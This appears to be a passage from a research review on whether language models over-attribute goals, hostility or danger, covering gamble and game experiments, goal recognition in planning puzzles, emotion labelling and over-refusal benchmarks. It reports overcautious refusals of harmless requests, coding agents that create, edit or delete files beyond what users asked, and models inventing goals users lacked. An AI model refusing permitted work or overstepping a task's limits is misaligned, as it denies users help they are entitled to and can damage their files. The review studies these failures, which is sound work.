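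Other recent studies measure how models themselves gamble. This is weaker evidence, since a model that gambles carefully may still correctly predict that other people will be careless.

- Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with maximising expected payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. The gambles resembled classic ones that bring out human departures from that rule, which helps explain the very low human figure. Comparisons between versions of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning made most of the difference.
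- In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 3% of the time when it had the lower. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 84% and 11%.
- Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, being more cautious and more sensitive to what was at stake.

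*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains even without explicit instructions to do so. Stating the goal in the prompt therefore doesn't seem to be what produces this behaviour.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a different pattern in models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six preference questions.

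Two problems from a famous 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky show what a typical human answer can look like. In the first, people receive $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. Most take the $500. In the second, people receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most gamble. Counting the initial money, both problems offer $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Because the paper is so well known, a model may give the human answer from having read about these problems, which would not help it much with an unfamiliar choice.

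### Seeing a schemer in a simple opponent

Unlike gambles, games have an opponent, so it becomes possible to attribute too much thought to someone else. Researchers classify players' reasoning about their opponents by level. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent at all and, for example, keeps repeating favourite moves. As with the depths of reasoning described earlier, a player at each higher level expects an opponent one level below and plays the best reply, so the best level is always one above the opponent's.

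In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to an opponent who nearly always plays rock out of habit is paper. A player who hypermentalizes might suspect a trap, thinking that the opponent expects paper and is about to switch to scissors. The player therefore chooses rock to beat scissors. But the opponent plays rock as usual, and the player draws a round that paper would have won.

Similarly, in the bargaining simulations by Alon and colleagues mentioned earlier, one agent repeatedly offers to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or gets nothing. A cunning proposer can make its offers look random, so the receiver concludes that rejecting one won't improve the next. The receivers who reasoned deeply enough to see through this trick were the ones who misjudged sincere partners.

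### Two games with real players

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, tested 2,099 model agents (separate runs of a model) and 251 people in two games. In the first, the inspection game, the player acts as an employee and chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The paper's equations imply that shirking earns 1 point if the employer doesn't inspect and nothing if the employer does, while working always earns half a point. The employer was an algorithm that tracked the employee's choices and also allowed for how the employee would react to its own choices.

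Some agents had to predict the employer's move before choosing. The table gives average earnings per round on this scale.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | not run |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not run |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

With the ordinary prompt, the three weaker models took too little account of the employer and earned less than they would have by working in every round. GPT-4.1 worked in only 5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1%, although the employer kept catching them.

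Predicting first helped all three models, even those that predicted poorly. GPT-4.1 beat chance, DeepSeek did not, and Gemini did worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so some of the improvement probably came from becoming less predictable. Higher earnings are therefore weak evidence that a model understood its opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors is the better test of hypermentalizing because the opponents differed in their depth of reasoning. Players faced algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2 for 40 rounds each, gaining a point for a win and losing one for a defeat. GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against every opponent. With each step up in the opponent's level, GPT-5's average score per round rose by 0.06 points, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to make a prediction before moving halved its decline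 but did not significantly change its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues estimated from the moves how deeply each player was reasoning. GPT-5 used the right depth most often against all three opponents, while people and DeepSeek did so clearly only against the simple, level-0 opponent. So no group usually credited the simple opponent with too much calculation. Among players capable of the deepest reasoning, GPT-5's estimated beliefs about that opponent's level were also more accurate than people's.

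GPT-5 had no time limit and its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had three seconds to move and had to remember the rounds. These advantages make the comparison with people unfair, but they don't account for GPT-5's success in recognising a simple opponent as simple. The estimates of depth leave out the 45% of rounds in which the moves did not clearly indicate one level.

### Which errors these experiments could detect

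| Experiment | Error it could detect | Error it could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting gambles | Expecting people to calculate too well | Inferring the wrong goal, since the prompt gave the goal |
| Inferring preferences from choices | Reading choices differently from other people | A mistake that models and human readers share |
| Predicting moves in repeated games | Predicting real people badly | Whether the model expected too much or too little retaliation |
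| Inspection game | Paying too little attention to an opponent | Seeing a schemer in a simple opponent, since the employer was never simple |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Seeing a schemer in a simple opponent | Inferring hostility or high stakes where there are none |

The last gap comes from the rules of rock-paper-scissors. One player's win is the other's loss, so every opponent really is trying to beat the player, and each round is worth only a point. A model could judge perfectly how deeply such an opponent reasons and still wrongly infer malice from a curt email.

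## Planning tasks: adding goals the person does not have

Researchers test planning software with puzzles that involve even less drama than rock-paper-scissors. Someone wants one block on top of another, or a parcel at a certain depot, and there is no opponent. If a model still attributes goals to the person that they don't have, a bias toward dramatic motives is unlikely to be the reason.

### Working backwards from a few blocks

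Inverse planning infers a goal by asking which goal would make someone's actions sensible. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table and a person puts B on A. An observer considers three possible goals:

- a tower of two, with B on A
- a tower of three, with B on A and C on B
- A on top of C

For each goal, the observer works out how someone pursuing it efficiently would begin. Putting B on A is the right first move for either tower, but a mistake for someone who wants A on C, because B would have to come off again. Suppose people who want either tower start by putting B on A 90% of the time, and people who want A on C do so 5% of the time. If the three goals are equally common, Bayes' rule gives each tower a probability of just under 49% and the third goal about 3%.

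An observer therefore can't tell from one move whether the person has a small goal or a larger one that contains it. An observer who says the person wants a tower of three has added a goal without evidence. The person's next action is more informative. Suppose people walk away 90% of the time when they have what they want and 5% of the time when they don't. If this person now walks away, the probability that they wanted only a tower of two rises to 94%.

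People seem to reason in roughly this way. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, showed 60 people a single action on a set of blocks and asked which of two structures the builder was aiming for. In other trials, people saw the finished structure and judged which action had come first. A program simulated the builder's possible plans, including the effort of each movement and the effect of gravity. Its judgments were close to people's, with a correlation of 0.88, and it outperformed a leading OpenAI model that can process images.

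### Hidden goals and invented ones

People often leave part of what they want unsaid. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The chatbot pays at once from the customer's current account and triggers overdraft fees. The customer had assumed it would schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month.

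The experiment turns this problem into puzzles in five standard domains: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches), Driverlog (deliveries by truck), Rovers (planetary exploration) and Satellite (taking images from orbit). The person in each puzzle has four or five goals on average, but the robot knows only about two of them. The person is also wrong about some facts of the starting position. A model receives the robot's goals, the actual starting position, the person's version of it and the plan the person expects the robot to follow. It then has to list all the person's goals.

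With the better of two prompts, Gemma 4 26B found 30% to 49% of the hidden goals, depending on the domain, and Qwen3.5 27B found 44% to 75%. Mistral Small 24B, a small open model like the other two, found 33% in Blocksworld.

Under the same prompt, 5% to 25% of Qwen's answers and 7% to 22% of Gemma's also included at least one goal the person did not have. In Blocksworld, 82% of Mistral's answers did, with an average of four added goals in each of those answers. Mistral finished all 100 Blocksworld puzzles but only 56 of the other 400, because of time limits and long inputs, so its rate elsewhere is uncertain. A fourth model, Llama, finished too few puzzles to judge its rate.

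Gemma and Qwen missed real goals much more often than they invented goals. The prompt also encouraged invention by telling models to include "whatever missing goals you think the human wanted". Even so, the invented goals are relevant here, because some of what looks like a bias toward dramatic motives elsewhere may be a general tendency to add goals.

A simple explanation is that plans have side effects. Moving a block out of the way leaves it somewhere else, and a reader of the plan may suppose the person wanted it there. Sometimes the plan doesn't show which results the person wanted, and common sense doesn't help because a program generated the puzzles. Sikes and Sreedharan did not sort the invented goals by type or give the puzzles to people, so we don't know how many of these errors were avoidable.

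### Whether asking helps

No model asked a question unprompted, although the prompts required a final answer in a fixed format, which left little room for one. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to write questions first, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had been given the person's goals answered in the person's place. Gemma averaged two questions per puzzle, Qwen four and Mistral six. One question in Rovers was whether the person wanted an image sent back, given that the plan included calibrating for it. This is a good question because the answer helps distinguish a goal from a side effect.

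The table shows the results with the better of the original prompts. Each cell gives the percentage without the answers and then with them.

| Domain | Gemma: fully correct | Gemma: invented goals | Qwen: fully correct | Qwen: invented goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 / 42 | 19 / 38 | 19 / 27 | 25 / 38 |
| Childsnack | 20 / 18 | 19 / 39 | 24 / 13 | 12 / 51 |
| Driverlog | 31 / 32 | 7 / 23 | 39 / 31 | 7 / 41 |
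| Rovers | 22 / 21 | 22 / 44 | 52 / 37 | 5 / 34 |
| Satellite | 4 / 8 | 17 / 21 | 12 / 11 | 5 / 19 |

Asking questions helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld, where the other prompt gave a similar improvement, from 11% to 47%. Asking made Qwen clearly worse in Childsnack and Rovers. Both models invented goals more often in every domain once they had answers to their questions.

DeepSeek, which stood in for the person, was probably part of the problem. It sometimes listed every goal outright, so Gemma's improvement is weak evidence of its ability to infer them. DeepSeek also sometimes mixed false statements into correct answers, and it often explained what the robot should do, which a model could easily mistake for further goals.

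Extra questions can also bring in distracting information. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), models questioned a simulated user before starting a programming task, and their results often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### Scoring a list of candidates

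Sikes and Sreedharan's models had to come up with the goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models a list of candidate goals, about 14 on average, and some or all of the actions in a plan. The models divided a total score of 1 among the candidates. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score, even if tied.

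The baseline was a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are steps that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. The program scores each goal by the share of its landmarks the person has already reached. After the person puts B on A, the tower of two scores 1 out of 1 and the tower of three scores 1 out of 2, so the program ranks the tower of two higher and doesn't infer a further goal. The table shows accuracy across four domains.

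| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

Part of the early lead of GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, came from naming several goals at once. After seeing 10% of the actions, it named an average of 4.9 goals as tied for most likely, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. But it narrowed its answers as it saw more actions, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. GPT-OSS also wrote at least five times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, so longer reasoning may explain why it beat a more capable model.

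Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations. In one case, GPT-5.4 was given the whole plan but treated it as unfinished, like the observer who expects a tower of three. In another, GPT-OSS made the opposite mistake and treated an intermediate stage as the final result. GPT-4o sometimes chose one goal when several fitted equally well, and gave reasons that contradicted its own scores.

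Another approach uses ordinary software for the final calculation. In Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham's *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model lists possible goals and estimates how likely each action would be under each goal, and a program then applies Bayes' rule. When asked what someone searching an apartment was looking for, people were right 74.0% of the time, GPT-4 with this method 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone 34.0%. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of which beliefs and earlier actions to consider. It scored 75.5% on the full set of household questions, which also covers beliefs, while GPT-4o alone scored 44.0%.

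The method counters vivid guesses by making the model compare how well rival goals explain the same action. In one of Gelpí and colleagues' tests, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant to a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. A preference for Japanese food explains the detour, while the obvious guess, that the person likes Chinese food best, does not. The method gave 48.4% to the right order of preference, with Japanese food first, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly.

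But the method can't give any probability to a goal that isn't on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee copies every file from a work laptop to an external drive. Of 10,000 employees, 100 plan to steal data, and 90 of them would do this. Another 1,000 are about to get a new laptop, and 800 of them would do it. Of the remaining 8,900, about 45 would. The chance that this employee plans to steal data is then 90 in 935, or about 10%. If nobody lists the new laptop as a possible reason, the same calculation gives 90 in 135, or 67%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the second answer looks as rigorous as the first.

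In these systems the language model writes the list, so a model that generates dramatic motives first could leave out the mundane ones. Gelpí and colleagues warn that models may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses, and Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant ones. The restaurant test shows the value of including mundane explanations. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the method assigned a combined 41.8% to three such explanations: choosing at random, choosing according to plans after lunch, and taking whatever was convenient. GPT-4o assigned them a combined 12.6% when asked directly.

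### Assistants that do more than they were asked

An assistant that can edit files may act on a goal it wrongly attributes to the user. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one off partway through and had a language model continue as the user. In one test, this simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 still created, edited or deleted files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, Kimi reasoned that a question "might be inviting a solution" and then edited a file.

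The figures probably overstate the harm. When a person checked ten of these sessions, three of the flagged ones involved only comments or documents, which don't affect how a program runs. Kimi's guess is also reasonable, since people who ask why something is slow often want it fixed. But we can't learn from a simulated user how often real people want it fixed without being consulted.

Real users complain about such behaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 programming sessions for places where developers objected to what the assistant had done. Recurring problems included misreading what the developer wanted and overstepping the limits of the task, although problems overall became less frequent during the period studied.

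An unrequested action doesn't prove that the model inferred an extra goal. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 scenarios with harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the request in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code, but in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The model was the same, so the difference came from the surrounding software and its checks.

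Stating what the assistant is allowed to act on also reduces overstepping. In a small set of paired scenarios, removing that statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% for one model in Claude Code. The effect was smaller, at 2.6 percentage points, in a larger set of scenarios that also varied other features.

Inverse planning suggests that assistants should consider the narrowest reading of a request along with the others, do what every plausible reading requires, and ask about the rest. Every plausible reading of the tidying request includes deleting the junk files, but few include deleting the passwords. Someone who asks why a program is slow wants at least an explanation, so the assistant can give one and offer to fix the problem.

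The rule only works if the assistant notices that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran assistants 20,160 times on tasks with complete, ambiguous or missing instructions. Unclear or missing goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. When the limits on what the assistant could do were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected those limits fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the assistants did ask would have allowed much of the unfinished work to be completed but prevented few of the violations.

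## Emotion in online comments: neutral remarks read as disapproval

Emotion labelling measures over-attribution more directly than planning puzzles do, because "neutral" is one of the possible answers and people have labelled the same texts. The most widely used collection is GoEmotions, which contains 58,011 English comments from Reddit. Three to five readers labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or as neutral. Emotions and goals are different, but readers often infer a writer's goal from the emotion they perceive. For example, someone who hears disapproval in a remark will probably suppose that the writer wanted to criticise.

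### How often models and people choose each label

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four small models label 2,000 of these comments, 40 times each. For every label they calculated a rate difference, the model's average rate minus the readers'.

If one of four readers labels a comment as disapproval and 30 of a model's 40 answers include that label, the readers' rate is 0.25, the model's is 0.75, and the difference is +0.50. The table averages these differences over all 2,000 comments, so +0.182 means about 18 extra uses of the label per 100 comments. The last two columns add up the differences for the 11 labels GoEmotions classes as negative and the 12 it classes as positive.

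| Model | Disapproval | Anger | Amusement | Neutral | All negative | All positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.182 | +0.072 | +0.097 | −0.122 | +0.436 | +0.190 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.156 | +0.044 | +0.153 | −0.038 | +0.397 | +0.295 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.270 | +0.132 | +0.090 | −0.143 | +0.684 | +0.418 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.020 | +0.019 | +0.021 | +0.161 | +0.058 | −0.045 |

GPT, Claude and Llama over-predicted disapproval more than any other label, and they chose neutral too rarely. Inoshita and colleagues report in their summary that the shortfall in neutral was 0.12 to 0.14 for all three, but their full results show only 0.038 for Claude. Qwen was nearly calibrated on disapproval and chose neutral too often, so not all models have this bias.

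Some of the excess comes from models naming more emotions of every kind. Across the 28 labels, the differences between the models' and readers' rates add up to +0.57 for GPT, +0.76 for Claude and +1.00 for Llama. They would add up to zero if the models' and readers' totals were the same. The prompt told models to select every emotion that applied, while Inoshita and colleagues scaled the readers' rates to add up to 1 for each comment. This helps explain why models also over-predicted positive labels, and why Claude over-predicted amusement almost as much as disapproval. But in all three models, the excess was larger for negative labels than for positive ones. The scaling also can't explain the shortage of neutral, because it lowers the readers' rates and so makes any shortage look smaller.

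Disapproval is a mild emotion, so these results bear more on inferring hostility than on inferring high stakes. Anger rose in all four models, but fear rose by at most 0.020 and grief by at most 0.004. The fear and grief labels are rare, so even these small differences could be proportionally large. The results are also compatible with the models' charitable view of Dr Bauer, since a reader can think someone disapproves without suspecting malice.

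The sample's mix of comments has little effect on GPT's overall result. Comments on which no two readers agreed made up a quarter of the sample, compared with 6.3% of GoEmotions, but comments on which all readers agreed were over-represented too. Inoshita and colleagues measured the overall gap between a model's labels and the readers' on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Weighting their results by the proportions in GoEmotions changes GPT's gap only from 0.558 to 0.555. The paper does not break down individual labels by agreement, so the figure for disapproval could change more.

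Averages also don't show whether the comments that lost the neutral label were the ones that gained disapproval. *Contrastive Distillation of Emotion Knowledge from LLMs for Zero-Shot Emotion Recognition* (2025) lists ten randomly chosen GoEmotions comments with labels from the older GPT-4, which could use its own words. Readers had labelled four of them simply neutral. GPT-4 labelled "I AM CALLING THE POLICE" as urgency, fear and anger, and a remark about a company losing staff as concern and foreboding, among other things. It gave pleasant labels to the other two, about pizza and refrigerators, so the neutral comments in this tiny sample drew both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

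### Other signs of a negative bias

*Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas* (Greschner and Klinger, 2024) found a similar bias in German arguments. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, detected most of the anger and fear that people reported, but also assigned these emotions to many arguments for which people had not reported them.

A newer model may react more to the topic than to what the writer feels about it. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B tended to rate sentences from literature too negatively if they mentioned violence, death or crime, even where the context was positive. Such a sentence might celebrate a murderer's arrest, for example. The paper presents this as an observation and doesn't say how often it happened.

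Another possible reason is that small models mainly distinguish good from bad, which might lead them to read a neutral remark as one or the other. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) grouped the internal activations that GoEmotions comments produced in seven small models, without using the emotion labels. The clearest division was into two groups, largely positive and negative, and neutral comments did not fit neatly into either. But older Qwen models showed the same division, and Qwen3-8B over-predicts neutral, so the division can't fully explain why models misread neutral remarks.

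Results from dialogue look at first like a counterexample. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) tested four models on several sets of conversations. The models generally did better on neutral lines than on emotional ones. In one set of everyday conversations, their F1 scores on neutral lines were between 0.69 and 0.83. F1 combines the share of neutral lines a model finds with the share of its "neutral" answers that are correct.

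However, 83% of the lines in that set are neutral, so a program that called every line neutral would score about 0.91. Unless the models did worse than chance, even the best one must have assigned an emotion to at least about a sixth of the neutral lines. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the models also made the opposite mistake, often labelling disgust as neutral.

### Whether the readers' labels are right

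These comparisons treat readers' labels as correct, although readers often misjudge what writers feel, as described earlier. In one of the ten comments above, the writer tells someone that they are the one afraid of the internet and adds "Relax, bud." The human label is fear, but GPT-4's labels, condescension and annoyance, describe the writer much better.

In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), 59 people chose between the original human labels and GPT-4's, and they preferred GPT-4's 66% of the time on GoEmotions. This weakens the case that every extra label is a mistake. But the judges hadn't written the comments either, and they may have found a detailed label persuasive even when it was wrong.

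Comparing models' labels with writers' own labels gives stronger evidence of over-attribution than comparing them with readers' labels alone. In the study by Li and colleagues described earlier, people labelled 6.3% of their own social media posts as neutral. Other people labelled 4.1% to 4.4% as neutral, while the majority vote of five models did so for 0.1%, or about one post in 729. The models therefore missed almost all of the neutrality, while human readers missed only some, although these models date from 2023 and 2024.

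Many of the posts that their writers called neutral contained emotional language. A writer may type "ugh, Mondays" out of habit without feeling much. A model that relies on the words will infer annoyance, as most human readers would.

How often "neutral" is the right label also varies greatly with the setting. People presumably post on social media partly because they feel something, whereas customers mostly want a problem solved. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants played customers in 10,858 chat messages, and human readers labelled 49.4% of them neutral. A model that almost never answers "neutral" would mislabel six in every hundred posts in Li and colleagues' collection, but nearly half of these messages.

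### Whether models exaggerate intensity

A model could choose the right emotion and still exaggerate its strength. Inoshita and colleagues tested this with 2,000 sentences from the EmoBank dataset, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant). Arousal, the scale most relevant to drama, had the largest average error in three of the four models, at 0.62 points for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.51 for Llama.

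These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the models rated the sentences as too exciting or too calm. Qwen's error was smaller, at 0.40, but mainly because it kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale. The prompt also asked how the text would make a reader feel, which can differ from what the writer felt.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) found that, compared with people's ratings, models mostly underestimated emotional intensity in video rather than exaggerating it. On recordings of actors, all five models in the main comparison rated intensity too low, by 6% to 16% of the scale. On speeches in the Canadian parliament, the errors were smaller and mostly in the same direction. Models may interpret voices and faces differently from text, so this doesn't settle how they interpret written comments.

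The evidence from text is mixed. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hid the words that Reddit users had chosen for their own feelings in more than 33,000 posts, and asked models to fill them in. Three of the best models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", but also "grateful" and "relieved". They often replaced strong words with milder ones, such as "furious" with "angry" and "terrified" with "afraid", which is the opposite of dramatising. In 213 cases where GPT-4o's word differed clearly from the writer's, the majority vote of three emotion experts favoured the model's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times, so even experts apparently can't reliably identify what someone said they felt.

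### How a high correlation can hide a bias

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*. They asked models to rate words and images that large groups of people had already rated. For words, GPT-4o's ratings of happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. The correlation for arousal was lower, at 0.79.

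A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias. Suppose people rate the hostility of four remarks as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates them as 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 because the ratings rise together, even though the model rates every remark one point too hostile. Subtracting the average human rating from the average model rating would reveal the error. Ogg and colleagues report correlations, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o had such a bias.

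The two studies also differ in how well the models ranked the material. In Inoshita and colleagues' study, the correlation between models' and readers' rates across comments was only 0.23 to 0.31 for disapproval, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude. People usually express gratitude with words such as "thanks", whereas disapproval often depends on context. Inoshita and colleagues scored how openly the wording of comments reveals each emotion, and this score correlated at 0.51 with how well models and readers agreed. Ogg and colleagues used single words, which need no context. Rates based on three to five readers are also noisy, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect model.

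### Correcting the labels

If a model over-predicts disapproval by a steady amount, a correction should be easy. Inoshita and colleagues tried three methods, fitting each to part of the human-labelled sample and testing it on the rest:

- Temperature scaling makes a model's distribution over all labels flatter or sharper.
- Bias correction subtracts each label's average excess.
- Isotonic regression learns, for each label, which human rate goes with each model rate. It might learn, for example, that when a model chooses disapproval 60% of the time, readers choose it 20% of the time. A higher model rate can never translate into a lower human one.

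The table shows the remaining gap between models and readers, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

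Isotonic regression reduced the gap by 12.0% for GPT, 11.8% for Claude and 14.4% for Llama. It made Qwen slightly worse, as did bias correction.

Subtracting a label's average excess removed only 5% to 11% of the gap for the three models with the negative bias. This subtraction is much like correcting a bad prior in the goodbye message example, so it would have removed most of the gap if a bad prior were the main problem. These models also misjudge which comments express which emotion, which no fixed adjustment can repair.

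Training on examples seems to help more. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on GoEmotions labels, had a gap of 0.299, although its training data may have included some of the test comments. On comments where all readers agreed, its gap was 0.10, compared with 0.45 to 0.56 for GPT, Claude and Llama. Inoshita and colleagues did not test larger models or give any of the four models worked examples in the prompt, so stronger models might have a smaller gap without special training.

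## Harmless requests refused as if they were malicious

A chatbot that treats a harmless request as dangerous often gives no help at all, while one that reads disapproval into a neutral comment may still reply usefully. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The standard example is a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, which means shutting down a running program. In 2023, users of the forum Hacker News discussed a refusal of this request by Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

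If the model refused because it thought the programmer wanted to kill someone, that would be an extreme case of over-attributing a dramatic motive. But it might instead have reacted to the word "kill" without inferring anything about the programmer, or understood the request and refused out of caution. We can't tell from a refusal rate which explanation is right.

### Tests built from lookalikes

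*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the first widely used test of such refusals, has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It has 25 questions of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

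The table shows the results from 2023. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Safe questions: refused | Safe questions: partly refused | Unsafe questions: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
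| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

GPT-4 came closest to telling safe questions from unsafe ones. It fully refused 16 safe questions, 13 of which were about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

To build *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests and turn each into five harmless ones that other models would probably refuse. Three more models then voted on whether each harmless version was safe. The collection has 600 harmful prompts and 80,000 harmless ones, including about 1,000 "hard" prompts that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard prompts, Claude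 3.5 Sonnet 43.8% and GPT-4o 6.7%.

These rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary conversations, because Cui and colleagues chose hard prompts that models had already refused. Some of the refusals may also be right. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. That could be about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the whole hard set, and selecting prompts that models refuse would tend to pick these out. Other prompts are ambiguous, such as an OR-Bench prompt that asks for "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered", which could come from someone worried about burglars or someone hiding money from a spouse.

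### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026

Leading models now make few mistakes on XSTest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores of 0.95 to 0.99 out of 1 for six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026) found that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts. But the same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection.

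Small open models show a similar gap between easy and hard tests. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B refused 4.0% of XSTest's safe questions and 30.6% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Over-refusal therefore has no single current rate. None of these collections is a random sample of what people ask, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

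In Jordan's tests, most of Claude Opus 5's refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts came from a separate classifier that screens incoming requests, so those refusals are not evidence that Opus 5 itself misread the person.

Models that take audio as input refuse much more often, at least on a test designed to mislead them. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) uses clips in which a synthetic voice speaks words that sound harmful on their own, over background sounds that make the words harmless, such as those of an emergency response or a sports event. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of these clips and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Across all 12 models, refusal rates ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for a small version of Gemini 2.5. People who checked a sample of the clips judged 95.3% harmless in context, so mislabelled clips can explain only a few of the refusals.

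### Reacting to words

Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how safety training could cause this. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, but those requests also contain harmless phrases, such as "create a video" or "Can you help me", which the model can learn to associate with refusing. "Can you help me" doesn't suggest malice, so a refusal it triggers need not involve any judgement about the user.

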